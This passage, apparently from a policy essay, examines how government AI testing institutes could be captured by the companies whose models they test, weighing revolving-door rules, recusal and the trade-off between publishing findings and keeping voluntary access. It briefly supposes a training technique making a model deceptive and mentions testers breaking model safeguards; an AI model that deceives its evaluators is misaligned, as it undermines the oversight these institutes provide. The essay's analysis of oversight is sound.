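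Redaction matters most when a finding is bad for the company and involves confidential methods. If METR concluded that a training technique was making a model deceptive, it might struggle to explain this without describing the technique. Readers could judge the arrangement better if each report said how much the company had removed and why.

### What each view would recommend

People who fear regulatory capture would look at what an institute depends on. Politicians supply its budget, companies supply the models it tests, and both could offer its staff their next jobs. Stigler would probably care less about who had worked at OpenAI than about whether the institute could test a model without the company's permission. People who attribute capture to officials' past and future employers would also require staff to sell their shares in AI companies and to wait before joining a company whose models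 they had tested.

Those who want more insiders would raise salaries and let staff return to industry. An institute that pays a tenth of the market rate depends on idealists, who may be too few and who often share an outlook, as Christiano's critics complained. Che argues that officials work harder when they hope to impress future employers. This fits red teaming well, because a tester who breaks a model's safeguards in a few hours has shown a skill that companies want to hire. But the prospect of a company job rewards her for finding flaws, not for telling the public about them.

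A third approach would match the rules to the work. The SEC kept its new accountants away from their old firms' clients for their first year, and an institute could likewise keep new testers away from their former companies' models. Under De Chiara and Schwarz's conditional ban, an expert could join a company only if he had reported evidence against it. Nearly every tester would qualify, because the British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. The rule would have to depend on how serious the reported flaw was, which is a matter of judgment. If Congress let the American center license auditors, a favor from its staff would be worth more to a company, and stricter rules would make more sense.

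None of this would have helped Burns or kept the center's reports public in June. Politicians made both decisions, so the relevant protections are a purpose set by Congress and an inspector general with a legal right to the files, both of which the Digital Service lacked. Congress could also set a deadline for publishing findings, with exceptions for details that would help an attacker.

### How AI testing differs from the earlier cases

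Recusal works at the NSF partly because proposals come from many universities, but the American center has agreements with only five developers. If testers were assigned at random and the center tested the five equally, someone who had worked for one of them would have a conflict 20 percent of the time, and someone who had worked for two, as Burns had, would have one 40 percent of the time. A team of testers can arrange its work to avoid such conflicts, but a director can't. The companies also deal with the institute constantly, which is the dangerous case in De Chiara and Schwarz's model.

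The gap between government and industry pay is larger than in any of the four programs. Unlike most dollar-a-year men and rotators, a British tester gives up most of her income, so she isn't being paid to favor a company. But a company's job offer afterwards may be worth more than any that an earlier official could expect.

Companies in Britain and America can release an AI product whatever the testers find, so a lenient tester does not let a dangerous one through. A friendly tester could only give the company a reassuring line in the system card or keep quiet about a flaw. The studies of patent examiners and SEC lawyers measured grants, damages and charges, so they could not have detected such favors.

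Voluntary access has no close parallel in the history. The War Production Board could order a carmaker to stop building cars, and the Atomic Energy Commission could refuse a license. An institute without such powers has to weigh each harsh report against the next invitation. Suppose that publishing a finding would do good worth W. With probability p, the company would respond by withholding its next n models, and each test of those would have been worth V. Publishing is then worthwhile only if

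W > p × n × V

Suppose there is a one in four chance that a company will refuse further testing if an institute publishes a finding, and the institute would otherwise run four more tests, each with a value of 10. The expected loss from publishing is 10, so an institute weighing the two would leave a finding with a value of 6 unpublished, even if nobody there had been dishonest. A legal right to test the models brings the chance of refusal close to zero, which makes any valuable finding worth publishing. The British institute's record suggests that the chance may already be low for the largest companies, perhaps because refusing a government tester would itself make news. A company with less of a reputation to protect would risk less by refusing.
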